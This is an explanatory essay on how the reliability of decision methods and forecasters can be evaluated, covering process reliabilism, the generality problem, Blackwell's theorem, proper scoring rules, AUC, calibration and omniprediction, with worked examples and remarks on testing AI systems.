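# Can the reliability of a decision method be evaluated, and what follows for claims made by AI systems?

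## What does it mean to call a decision method reliable?

A decision method is any repeatable procedure that takes in evidence and produces an answer or a choice. A doctor uses one to read a scan, a bank uses one when it runs loan applicants through a scoring formula, and a person uses one when they ask a language model whether a news story is true. Anyone who depends on such a method wants to know how often it gets things right. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what that question means, and engineers who test AI systems now face several of the same difficulties.

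An output is whatever the method delivers on one occasion, such as a diagnosis, a refusal of credit, or the verdict "true". Calling an output correct requires a standard of success, and the standard differs from one kind of thing to another. According to *How to Think about Reliability* (Alston 1995), a medicine succeeds when the patient improves, a clock when it shows the right time, a map when it represents places and distances accurately, and a way of forming beliefs when the beliefs are true. A verdict on a claim is correct if it accepts a true claim or rejects a false one.

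A success rate also needs a range, the set of cases over which it is measured. A thermometer can be reliable even though it would fail on the surface of the sun, because we don't mean that it works there when we call it reliable. Alston asked for a range with enough cases and enough variety among them. A fair arithmetic test, for instance, mixes easy and hard problems. For beliefs, he chose the kinds of situation that people typically encounter, and he accepted that this boundary is vague and shifts as technology and culture change. People disagree about which range is right, especially for AI systems.

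The reliability of a method is how often it gives correct outputs, or its propensity to give them, over a stated range of cases. Reliability comes in degrees, so a person who calls a method "reliable" without qualification has at least a rough minimum in mind.

### Frequency and propensity

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman made reliability a central idea in the theory of knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, where reliability is the tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. On this view, called process reliabilism, a person can hold a justified belief without knowing that it is justified or being able to defend it.

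Good eyesight, memory and careful reasoning pass Goldman's test, while wishful thinking and guesswork fail it. Goldman named no exact threshold, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it below 100% and presumably well above 50%. Sound reasoning from false premises will often reach a false conclusion, and the fault lies with the premises. Goldman therefore called a process that starts from other beliefs conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. By the same standard, a scoring formula can be conditionally reliable even when someone has given it wrong data.

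A method's "tendency" to produce correct outputs can mean either a frequency or a propensity. Reliability as a frequency is the share of correct outputs among the cases that actually occur, while reliability as a propensity is the share that would be correct over a suitable run of cases, even if no one ever runs them. Goldman left the choice open because people normally expect the two figures to agree and so don't distinguish them.

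Alston thought reliability was plainly a propensity to succeed rather than a frequency of past success, since a new thermometer may be perfectly reliable before anyone has used it. Frequency is also misleading when the record is short. A method that someone has used once, with success, has a frequency of 100%, which is no reason to trust it. Ten successes in a row are weaker evidence than they look, because a method with an 80% propensity to succeed will produce such a run about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

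A track record can also mislead because reliability changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Matthew Frise: weather forecasts are better now than they were twenty years ago, so a success rate over the whole twenty years would understate how far one should trust tomorrow's forecast. The propensity reading handles these cases better. *Beyond transparency* (2025), an essay on the philosophy of algorithms, adopts this reading for that field, holding that an algorithm's propensity to give true outputs matters and not merely its track record. Frequencies remain important because, as Alston himself stressed, counting successes over a suitable range is the most direct way to estimate a propensity.

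### Two methods compared

How reliable a method is can depend heavily on the range of claims it judges. Suppose, for example, that methods A and B each judge the same 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. Method A accepts 90% of the true claims and rejects 80% of the false ones. Method B is stricter, accepting 60% of the true claims and rejecting 95% of the false ones. A rejects 10 true claims and accepts 180 false ones, for a total of 190 errors. B rejects 40 true claims and accepts 45 false ones, for a total of 85.

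Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 claims are true and that neither method has changed in any way.

| | A, 100 true | B, 100 true | A, 500 true | B, 500 true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 90 | 60 | 450 | 300 |
| True claims missed | 10 | 40 | 50 | 200 |
| False claims rejected | 720 | 855 | 400 | 475 |
| False claims accepted | 180 | 45 | 100 | 25 |
| Total errors | 190 | 85 | 150 | 225 |
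| Accuracy | 81% | 91.5% | 85% | 77.5% |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 33% | 57% | 82% | 92% |

B is more accurate than A in the first pool and less accurate in the second. If *s* is the share of true claims in a pool, A's error rate is 0.10*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) and B's is 0.40*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*). The two rates are equal when *s* is one third. B makes fewer errors when *s* is lower than that, and A makes fewer when it is higher. Reporting that B is "91.5% accurate" without describing the pool therefore gives readers very little information about how accurate B will be in other pools.

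The ranking reverses purely because the mix of cases has changed, not because of anyone's goals. Every error counts equally here, whereas a user who fears one kind of error more than the other would weight them differently.

The last row of the table shows that one must also decide which outputs to count. Accuracy counts all verdicts, including rejections. A reader who sees only the claims that a method accepts will care more about what share of those are true, and on that measure B leads in both pools. This matters for applying Goldman's theory because he counted the beliefs that a process produces. If a person believes whatever A accepts and forms no belief when A rejects a claim, only a third of the resulting beliefs in the first pool are true. If the person also disbelieves whatever A rejects, 81% are true. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophical paper on when predictions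 justify belief, equates a user's chance of forming a true belief with the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. Of the two people described here, this is correct only for the one who also disbelieves what A rejects.

### The generality problem

Suppose A has just accepted a claim from the first pool, and someone asks how reliable the process behind that verdict was. The process can be accurately described either as "A giving a verdict", which has a success rate of 81%, or as "A accepting a claim", which has a success rate of 33%.

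A single belief or verdict happens once and is either right or wrong, so only a type of process can have a success rate. Every event belongs to many types, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the generality problem. Goldman saw the difficulty in 1979, and Conee and Feldman gave the best-known version in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. Her belief results from vision, which is fairly reliable. It also results from matching a characteristic maple-like appearance to the word "maple", which is more reliable. A third description is that she classified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass.

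Neither very narrow nor very broad types help. On the frequency reading, a type that contains only this one event has a success rate of either 100% or 0%. Careful and careless reasoning get the same score if the type is as broad as "inferring". Conee and Feldman concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

In 1995, Alston had already proposed a way to identify the relevant type of process. He argued that when a person forms a belief, the mind applies a function that turns certain features of the input into a belief, and that this function determines the type. He also described such functions as habits of mind. Conee and Feldman objected that a person may exercise several habits at once. For example, Smith may be concentrating, recalling which species grow in the area and counting the points on a leaf.

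The most recent survey, *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026), describes a proposal by Jack Lyons that identifies the process with the algorithm the mind runs, together with the psychological variables that affect it, such as how the person allocates attention. It also reports experiments by Martin Jönsson, who showed people clips from television crime dramas and asked how a character had arrived at a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half of the participants chose the same verb, so ordinary speakers evidently share some sense of how to sort processes into types. But people could agree on a verb and still not know whether to quote 81% or 33% for method A.

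Alston's answer works better for a written formula or a fixed computer program than for Smith, because an engineer can inspect the function that turns inputs into outputs instead of guessing at it. But Conee and Feldman also ask reliabilists to specify the situations over which a process must succeed, and a full description of the function does not specify them. For example, Method A runs the same function on both pools but scores 81% on one and 85% on the other.

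### Three separate questions

People who debate decision methods often conflate three questions: whether a method is reliable, whether anyone can find out if it is, and whether its reliability depends on what the method is for.

Whether a method is reliable depends partly on the world in which people use it. Beddor points out that eyesight, which is a good guide to nearby objects, would be a bad one in a world full of mirages and optical illusions. Nobody could tell by reasoning alone which of these worlds they lived in.

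A method is evaluable if someone who does not yet trust it can get evidence of how reliable it is. This is different from being reliable. An unused thermometer may be accurate before anyone can know that it is, and a poor weather forecaster is unreliable but very easy to evaluate.

A much-discussed example by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, from 1980, depends on this difference. Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right. He has never checked them and has no evidence for or against his power. One morning he believes, on a hunch, that the US president is in New York. The simplest form of process reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, but BonJour thought Norman was being irrational. Goldman later answered that Norman does have evidence against his having the power, since someone who had it would surely have noticed hunches that checked out. Beddor finds this reply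 attractive and tests it on an infant Norman, who has had no time to notice anything. He is inclined to call the infant's belief justified, but grants that other readers may judge differently.

The disagreement is about justification, since the example stipulates that Norman's hunches are reliable. Norman could evaluate them by writing them down and comparing them with the newspapers, but he has never done so. A method can therefore be reliable and open to evaluation even though no one yet has any reason to rely on it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar distinction from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which "animal" knowledge requires only reliable processes, while "reflective" knowledge also requires a justification of the methods themselves.

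There are ways to get evidence of reliability besides counting correct answers. Computational reliabilism, which *Beyond transparency* defends, extends Goldman's theory to algorithms and uses what it calls reliability indicators. In its example of a microscope, the indicators include the proper working of the instrument, the scientist's command of the right methods and other scientists' acceptance of the observation. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. *Beyond transparency* holds that indicators confer reliability, but it seems safer to treat them as evidence of it, since a community's approval does not make a faulty microscope accurate. Alston's remarks on indirect evidence also suggest a limit. One can infer that a new process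 is reliable from its likeness to a proven one, but somebody must first have counted the proven one's successes.

Goal-independence is the thesis that one can assess a method's reliability without reference to the purposes its outputs serve. The table for A and B gives it some support, because anyone can check the counts without knowing why somebody wanted the verdicts. Alston's list of medicines, clocks and maps counts against it, at least for instruments, since what counts as success for each of them depends on its use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes purpose in its definition of reliability as an AI system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function". A defender of goal-independence can reply that purposes only help to select the standard of correctness and the range, and that the success rate is a plain fact once people have fixed both. An opponent will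 answer that there is no success rate until people have fixed the standard and the range.

AI systems make all three questions pressing. On whether a system is reliable, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, measures capability but does not establish reliability. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and they count a right answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, found only small overall gains in reliability across 24 months of model development, with moderate progress on one benchmark and barely any on another. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other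 models, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. Finding out whether a system is reliable is hard because the evidence goes out of date, and Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts of a system whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. It is also hard because people ask these systems questions whose answers they cannot check independently. A general-purpose model's purpose is harder to define than a thermometer's because the model has no single intended function, and the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that nobody can foresee every reliability problem in a system with so many uses.

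## Can one method be better than another for every goal?

In the pool with 100 true claims, method A makes 190 errors and method B makes 85. Adding the errors together gives equal weight to a missed truth and a false alarm (the acceptance of a false claim), and few users would weigh them equally. A clinic screening for a treatable cancer would rather call back several healthy people than send one sick person home. A newspaper editor deciding which allegations to print has the opposite preference, and would drop several true stories to avoid publishing a false one.

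The loss ratio, *c*, is how many times worse a missed truth is than a false alarm for the person using the method. If a false alarm is a loss of 1, a missed truth is a loss of *c*. A raises 180 false alarms and misses 10 truths, for a total loss of 180 + 10*c*. B raises 45 false alarms and misses 40 truths, for a total loss of 45 + 40*c*. The totals are equal when *c* is 4.5, so B is better for anyone with a lower ratio and A is better for anyone with a higher one.

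The break-even value of *c* also depends on *s*, the share of claims in the pool that are true. A is better when *c* exceeds (1 − *s*)/(2*s*), which is 4.5 when a tenth of the claims are true and 0.5 when half are.

Suppose a method C accepts 90% of true claims, as A does, and rejects 95% of false ones, as B does. In the first pool, its total loss is 45 + 10*c*.

| Cost ratio | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
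|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 185 | 65 | 50 |
| 1 | 190 | 85 | 55 |
| 4.5 | 225 | 225 | 90 |
| 20 | 380 | 845 | 245 |

C's loss is always 135 units lower than A's and 30*c* units lower than B's. C is therefore better than both for every user who minds missed truths at all, whatever the mix of true and false claims. An evaluator can recommend C over A and B without knowing what the verdicts are for.

### Blackwell's theorem

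The statistician David Blackwell studied when one method is better than another for every goal. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used "experiment" for any source of data whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. A method's verdict on a claim is one such source, and the unknown state is whether the claim is true. The user may act on the result in any way or ignore it. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, its user can match any combination of expected losses that the other makes possible.

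The theorem connects this idea to noise. One source is a garbled version of another if someone could produce its results by randomly altering the other's results, without making new observations. B is a garbled version of C. Keeping each of C's acceptances with a probability of 66.5%, and turning each of its rejections into an acceptance with a probability of 1.8%, gives a method that accepts 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones, as B does. Randomly keeping 98.2% of C's acceptances and reversing 15.9% of its rejections reproduces A's error rates.

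Blackwell's theorem holds that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. "Every decision problem" here covers any prior probabilities and any loss function (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Half of the proof is simple. The owner of C could add the noise themselves and then do whatever the owner of B does, so B's owner can never have an advantage. To prove the converse, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) starts from a source that cannot be produced by adding noise to its rival. The results attainable with the rival form a convex set, and a plane can separate that set from any point outside it. The plane's coefficients give a prior and a decision problem in which the supposedly inferior source does better.

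In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two possible states, which is enough for claims that are either true or false. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes and noted that, with two states, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error.

Neither A nor B is a garbled version of the other, so some users are better off with A and others with B. Randomly discarding three quarters of A's acceptances would cut its false alarms from 180 to 45, the same as B's, but would keep only 22 or 23 true claims, against B's 60. Randomly accepting three quarters of B's rejections would raise the number of true claims it accepts from 60 to 90, the same as A's, but would raise its false alarms to about 686, against A's 180.

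A ranking that ignores goals therefore exists, but it is partial. It places C above A and B but does not rank A against B. Measuring the total information in each source would not complete the ranking, because, as *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains, what matters is how much of that information is relevant to the decision.

Blackwell's order also differs from a ranking by reliability. A method that reversed every verdict C gives would be right only 5.5% of the time in the first pool, where C is right 94.5% of the time. It would still be exactly as informative as C, because a user who knew about the reversal could undo it. Blackwell's order compares what a fully informed user could get out of each source. People who obey a method's verdicts, or who don't know its error rates, may do much worse.

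### The weighting inside a score

Many methods give a probability instead of a verdict, and people usually grade such forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes drawing a ball at random from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the distances between each probability and the truth, which is 1 for the colour drawn and 0 for the others. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third then gets a penalty of 4/3, while a person who absurdly gives every colour a probability of zero gets a lower penalty of 1, whichever ball is drawn.

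The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. For a forecast probability *x*, the Brier penalty is (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. The log penalty is −ln *x* if the claim is true and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is false. Neither formula has a term for the consequences of errors, so both look like measures of pure accuracy.

Suppose a user acts on a claim whenever its forecast exceeds a threshold *t*, and loses *t* from a false alarm and 1 − *t* from a miss. If the claim has probability *p*, the average loss is (1 − *p*)*t* from acting and *p*(1 − *t*) from not acting. Acting has the smaller average loss exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the best threshold for this user. A miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. A clinic for which a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm should therefore act above 10%, and an editor for whom a false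 alarm is four times worse than a miss should act above 80%.

Now average over a crowd of users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is *x* and the claim is false, everyone with a threshold below *x* has acted and loses *t*, for an average loss of

∫₀ˣ *t* d*t* = *x*²/2.

If the claim is true, everyone with a threshold above *x* has failed to act and loses 1 − *t*, for an average loss of

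∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *x*)²/2.

These are half the two Brier penalties. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does the same calculation with losses twice as large and gets the full Brier score. If the crowd instead has weight 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) at each threshold, the two integrals become −ln(1 − *x*) and −ln *x*, which is the log score. That weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so the log score gives users with extreme cost ratios far more weight than the Brier score does.

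This is a general fact about proper scores. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) introduced a way of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions as special cases. Under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses of threshold users, and the rules differ only in their weights. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares this to the Fourier transform, which represents a complicated signal as a sum of simple waves. The plain error rate is one such average, with all the weight on *t* = ½, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

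The weights can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose that 98 of 100 claims prove true, and that one forecaster gives every claim a probability of 0.9999 while another gives every claim 0.9. Lower scores are better under both the Brier and log rules. The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.026) but the worse log score (0.184 against 0.149).

The choice between these forecasters matters only to users with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.9999, because everyone else would take the same action on either forecast. Users in that range with thresholds below 0.98 do better by acting on every claim, so they gain from the bold forecaster. Those with thresholds above 0.98, for whom a false alarm is more than 49 times worse than a miss, do better by not acting, so they gain from the cautious one. The band from 0.9 to 0.98 outweighs the narrower band above it when all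 thresholds count equally, but the narrower band matters more under the log score's weights.

Real forecasters can also rank differently under different scores. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four services that forecast solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. On the log score, Trinity College had 0.587 and the Korean agency had an infinite penalty, which can arise only when a forecaster has called something impossible and it has happened. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in the paper, thought that treating such a mistake as "an unforgivable sin" was an unacceptable value judgment, though someone designing a safety system for a nuclear plant might well accept that judgment.

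Any choice of weights favours some users, so people who know their users can choose weights to suit them. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for models of medical risk by putting more weight on the thresholds that clinicians face. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does it for AI agents that state their chances of completing a task. It tests a score with extra weight on low thresholds, which penalises an agent more for reporting a high chance of success and then failing, because this overconfidence can delay a handover to a human.

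Schervish's theorem shows that a score can be written as a weighting of users, but choosing a score doesn't require adopting those users' goals. Somebody might choose the Brier score for its mathematical simplicity. Levinstein still thinks that treating measures of accuracy as measures of usefulness explains a good deal. A person with a 30% credence that it will rain doesn't yet know whether they will have to decide about an umbrella, a drive or a bet, but they can average over the decisions they expect and use the theorem to turn that average into a proper score. The average also determines which score they should use, a question that philosophers who treat accuracy as the only goal of belief have found hard to settle. Levinstein grants that those philosophers may yet find a justification that doesn't appeal to practice.

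Even so, caring only about accuracy doesn't settle which experiment is better in the pairs that Blackwell's ranking leaves unranked. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) asked when one experiment is at least as good as another on every proper scoring rule, and traced the answer to the conditions in Blackwell's 1953 paper. Someone who wants only accurate beliefs and has no preference among proper scores is therefore left with the same unranked pairs as someone with practical goals.

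A better reply for a defender of goal-independence is to refuse to average at all. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a Murphy diagram, which plots a forecaster's mean loss at every threshold from 0 to 1. Anyone can compute the curve from the forecasts and outcomes without knowing who will use them. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's throughout, that forecaster is better for every threshold user and on every proper score. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's solar-flare forecasts beat the Korean agency's in this way. Where two curves cross, the diagram shows which forecaster each user should prefer but doesn't establish an overall winner. Each method can therefore be assessed independently of goals, although the choice between methods may still depend on them.

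### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers have often hoped to rate classifiers with a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. A classifier of claims might give each one a score, and its user would accept every claim that scores above a threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted as the threshold moves. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. This definition doesn't take into account how much harm each kind of error does. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

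If one ROC curve lies strictly above another, its classifier does better at every threshold. *A User-Focused Approach* notes that for calibrated forecasts (those whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies), a higher ROC curve comes with a better result on every proper score. Curves that don't cross therefore reproduce the goal-free ranking. When curves cross, the AUC still ranks one classifier above the other, so that ranking must depend on a trade-off between some users and others.

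The British statistician David Hand identified the weights in 2009 and called the AUC incoherent because of them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) restates his result that the AUC of a calibrated classifier corresponds to an average of cost-weighted errors under an undesirable distribution of cost ratios. The distribution is undesirable because it comes from the classifier, with each threshold weighted by how many forecasts the classifier issues at that level.

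Methods A and B show the effect. In the first pool, 33% of the claims A accepts and 1.4% of those it rejects are true, so its verdicts amount to forecasts of 33% and 1.4%. B's verdicts amount to forecasts of 57% and 4.5%. A's AUC of 0.85 reflects the losses of users with thresholds of 33% and 1.4%, while B's AUC of 0.775 reflects the losses of users with thresholds of 57% and 4.5%. Hand objected that the harm each kind of error does to users is a fact about the users and can't depend on which classifier someone is testing.

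Hand proposed the H-measure instead, which averages the losses over one fixed distribution of cost ratios for all classifiers. Critics answered that this distribution is also a guess. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls Hand's assumptions arbitrary. It also reports that defenders of ROC analysis rejected them as unnatural and showed that the AUC is consistent under slightly different assumptions, which require no guess about costs. Hand assumes that each user sets the best possible cut-off for their own costs, and the AUC can be coherent if users choose their cut-offs in some other way.

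The defence shows that the AUC is coherent, but not that its weighting suits any particular user. The chance that a classifier ranks a random true claim above a random false one is a valid property of the classifier, and it doesn't depend on how bad each kind of error is. However, few users need to tell one true claim from one false one. Most have to accept or reject claims one at a time, and for them the AUC averages over decision problems that are mostly not their own.

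### One forecast for many users

The best argument for goal-independence is that a forecaster can leave users to judge how bad each kind of error would be for them. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the claims given probability *p*, a share *p* turn out true. When such a forecaster says 30%, the clinic with a threshold of 10% acts and the editor with a threshold of 80% doesn't, and both are right, because 30% of those claims are true. Anyone can check calibration by counting, without knowing what the forecasts are for.

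Users have swap regret if they could have done better by consistently replacing one response with another, such as refusing in every case where they acted on a 30% forecast. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision maker who relies on them alone has any swap regret. Perfect calibration is therefore what lets every user take the forecasts at face value.

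A good average score doesn't provide the same protection. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, applied here to 100 events, 50 of which happen. A forecaster always says either 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. A user can bet on or against each event. A bet on the event wins 0.9 units if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while a bet against it loses 0.9 if it happens and wins 0.1 if it doesn't. The user should therefore bet on any event with a probability above 10%. A user who always hears "50%" bets on every event and wins 40 units in total, while one who follows the forecaster with the better Brier score wins 30.

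But 20% of the events the forecaster calls impossible happen. If the forecaster said 20% and 80% instead, the forecasts would be calibrated, the user would bet on every event, and the winnings would rise to 40. Changing the scoring rule would not have solved the problem in general. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper score, a forecaster can match the base-rate forecaster on that score and still do badly on another. The base-rate forecaster is an imaginary rival who knows the overall frequency of the event in advance and forecasts it every time.

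Calibration does solve the problem. If a user's gains and losses on each event lie between −1 and 1, following the forecasts can leave them worse off than following the base rate by at most four times the calibration error. That error is the sum, over all forecast values, of the gap between the number of events the value implied and the number that occurred when that value was forecast.

Perfect calibration is stricter than users need. Suppose a forecaster who always says 50% shifts each forecast slightly toward the outcome, each by a different amount, giving values such as 50.01% and 49.98%. Each value now occurs only once, so the event's frequency at that value is either 0% or 100%, and the calibration error becomes enormous even though users are no worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define U-calibration error as the largest regret on any bounded proper score, where regret is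 the extra loss compared with the base-rate forecaster. Low U-calibration error is necessary and sufficient for every user to have low regret.

Low U-calibration error is also easier to achieve than low calibration error. Over *T* events, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes, a forecaster can keep expected U-calibration error growing no faster than about √*T*, which is the best possible rate even for a single known score. No method can guarantee a calibration error that grows more slowly than about *T* to the power 0.528. For events with two outcomes, the guarantee for all users at once is essentially as good as the guarantee for one. With more outcomes the guarantee is weaker, and forecasts that are well calibrated for each outcome separately can still serve some users badly.

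### Repeating the base rate

All these guarantees are weak, because a base-rate forecaster satisfies every one of them. A person who says "10%" about each of the 1,000 claims in the first pool has a calibration error of zero, and no user can do better by reading the 10% as something else. But the forecast doesn't help anyone tell a true claim from a false one. It ranks lowest in Blackwell's order, because anyone can turn any source into it by discarding the source's results.

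Replacing each verdict of A, B and C with the share of true claims among those that received it also produces calibrated forecasts.

| | Base rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for accepted claims | 10% | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| Forecast for rejected claims | 10% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Log score | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0.235 | 0.140 |

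All four are perfectly calibrated in this pool. C ranks first and the base rate last on both the Brier score and the log score, as Blackwell's theorem requires. B does better than A on the Brier score but worse on the log score. Calibration lets users apply their own costs to whichever forecast they receive, but it isn't enough to determine which forecaster they should use. The choice between A and B still depends on the user's goals.

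Research on omniprediction aims for a higher standard than the base rate. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) begins with a model that predicts whether a person has a certain disease. The same prediction might inform the decision to let someone go for a walk or work in a nursing home, and a mistake would have very different consequences in each case. Future treatments will bring costs that nobody can foresee. Machine learning practitioners usually pick one loss function (a formula for how bad each error is) and train a model to minimise it, which would mean training a new model for every decision.

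An omnipredictor is a single model whose predictions a user can adapt to any loss function in a broad family without looking at the data again. To adapt them, the user essentially treats them as true probabilities. For each loss function in the family, the result must be almost as good as that of the best rule for that loss function in some comparison class. This class sets the standard, as the base rate did before. If it contains only constant predictions, repeating the base rate may be enough. If it contains rules that use a patient's age and symptoms, an omnipredictor has to capture whatever predictive information those rules could have used.

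Gopalan and colleagues call calibration alone "a very weak property", and they build omnipredictors from a stronger one, multicalibration. It requires forecasts to match frequencies within each of a large collection of subgroups as well as overall. A forecaster who gives everyone a 10% chance of having a disease fails if 30% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have it. Researchers originally introduced multicalibration to prevent unfair treatment of particular groups, and its definition doesn't involve losses. Gopalan and colleagues nevertheless proved that it yields an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that satisfy some mild conditions. This strongly supports goal-independence, because the modeller can ignore users' goals during training and still serve all users about as well as the best rule in the class would.

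Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration for a class need not give an omnipredictor when the loss functions aren't convex. Building an omnipredictor also becomes much harder with more possible answers. To reach an error of order ε with *k* possible answers, the algorithm in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) needs a number of examples that includes a term proportional to *k*(1/ε)ᵏ⁺¹. For ε = 0.1, this expression equals 30,000 with three possible answers and 400,000 with four.

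Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, study a forecaster who sees some information about each case, gives a probability and then learns the outcome. They prove that no such forecaster can guarantee low regret for every user at once when users may score forecasts by any bounded proper loss, even if the comparison class contains just two simple linear rules. For any forecaster and any number of cases, there is a sequence of cases and a loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which the expected regret is at least one twelfth per case.

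This is consistent with the result of Kleinberg and colleagues, whose forecaster only has to keep up with the base rate. When a forecaster has to keep up with rules that use information about each case, the sharp thresholds of individual users become a problem. A user who acts only above 40% has a loss that jumps at 40%, and other users' losses jump elsewhere. Liu and colleagues construct a sequence of outcomes for which, in hindsight, there is always some threshold at which one of the two rules would have made no mistakes, while any forecaster must have made many. This is a worst case, and a forecaster may do considerably better on ordinary data.

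Low regret becomes possible again when the losses change gradually with the forecast. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that covers all "mixable" proper losses, a family that includes the Brier score, the log score and every proper loss without abrupt changes. Its regret grows roughly as the cube root of the number of cases, or about 100 for a million cases, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by much. Users with sharp thresholds can also have a guarantee, but the forecaster needs to know something about their goals in advance. A finite list of the losses they might have is enough.

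## Is truth the standard whatever one's goals are?

The comparisons of methods A, B and C assumed that accepting a truth or rejecting a falsehood is a success. Some philosophers, called epistemic instrumentalists, think it is a success only because people happen to have goals that true beliefs serve. In their view, norms for forming beliefs apply to us only as means to goals we have. If this view is correct, someone with unusual goals might be right to grade the same methods by a different standard.

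The philosopher W. V. Quine compared the study of good reasoning to engineering. Once an engineer knows what load a bridge must carry, it is a factual question which design will hold. Similarly, once we name truth or successful prediction as our goal, it is a factual question which ways of forming beliefs will achieve it. In *Epistemic Normativity*, Kornblith (1993) quotes Quine's description of this project as "the technology of truth-seeking" and asks what makes truth the goal. Other philosophers have proposed biological fitness as the goal, or a balance of truth with speed and comprehensiveness. McGrath points out in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* that one could even define a technology of false belief.

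Kornblith finds one possible answer in Goldman's work. If "justified" means both "good to believe" and "produced by a process that tends towards truth", then beliefs from such processes are good to believe by definition, but a definition can't give anyone a reason to care about what it defines.

### Judging methods by what their users value

Stephen Stich made this objection in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He imagined a culture whose members reason very differently from us. Their words for praising beliefs fit their way of reasoning as well as words like "justified" fit ours. Knowing what each culture's words mean wouldn't help anyone decide which way of reasoning to use.

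Stich proposed that the best cognitive system for a person is the one most likely to bring about whatever that person values for its own sake. He didn't think truth was usually among those things, or even a dependable means to them. One of his examples is Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies when it crashes. A false belief that made him miss the flight would have saved his life. Stich also argued that beliefs can be matched to states of the world in many ways. Our ordinary notion of truth uses one of them, and slightly different ones would yield slightly different notions, such as "truth*". He saw no reason, apart from familiarity, to prefer true beliefs to true* ones.

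In *The Value of Truth*, Loewer (1993) called Stich's conclusion "astonishing". Harry's case shows that a true belief can be harmful, but we can't learn much about methods from it. A traveller choosing a method for finding departure times has to consider all their flights, and a method that gives wrong times will make them miss a great many safe flights for every crash it helps them avoid.

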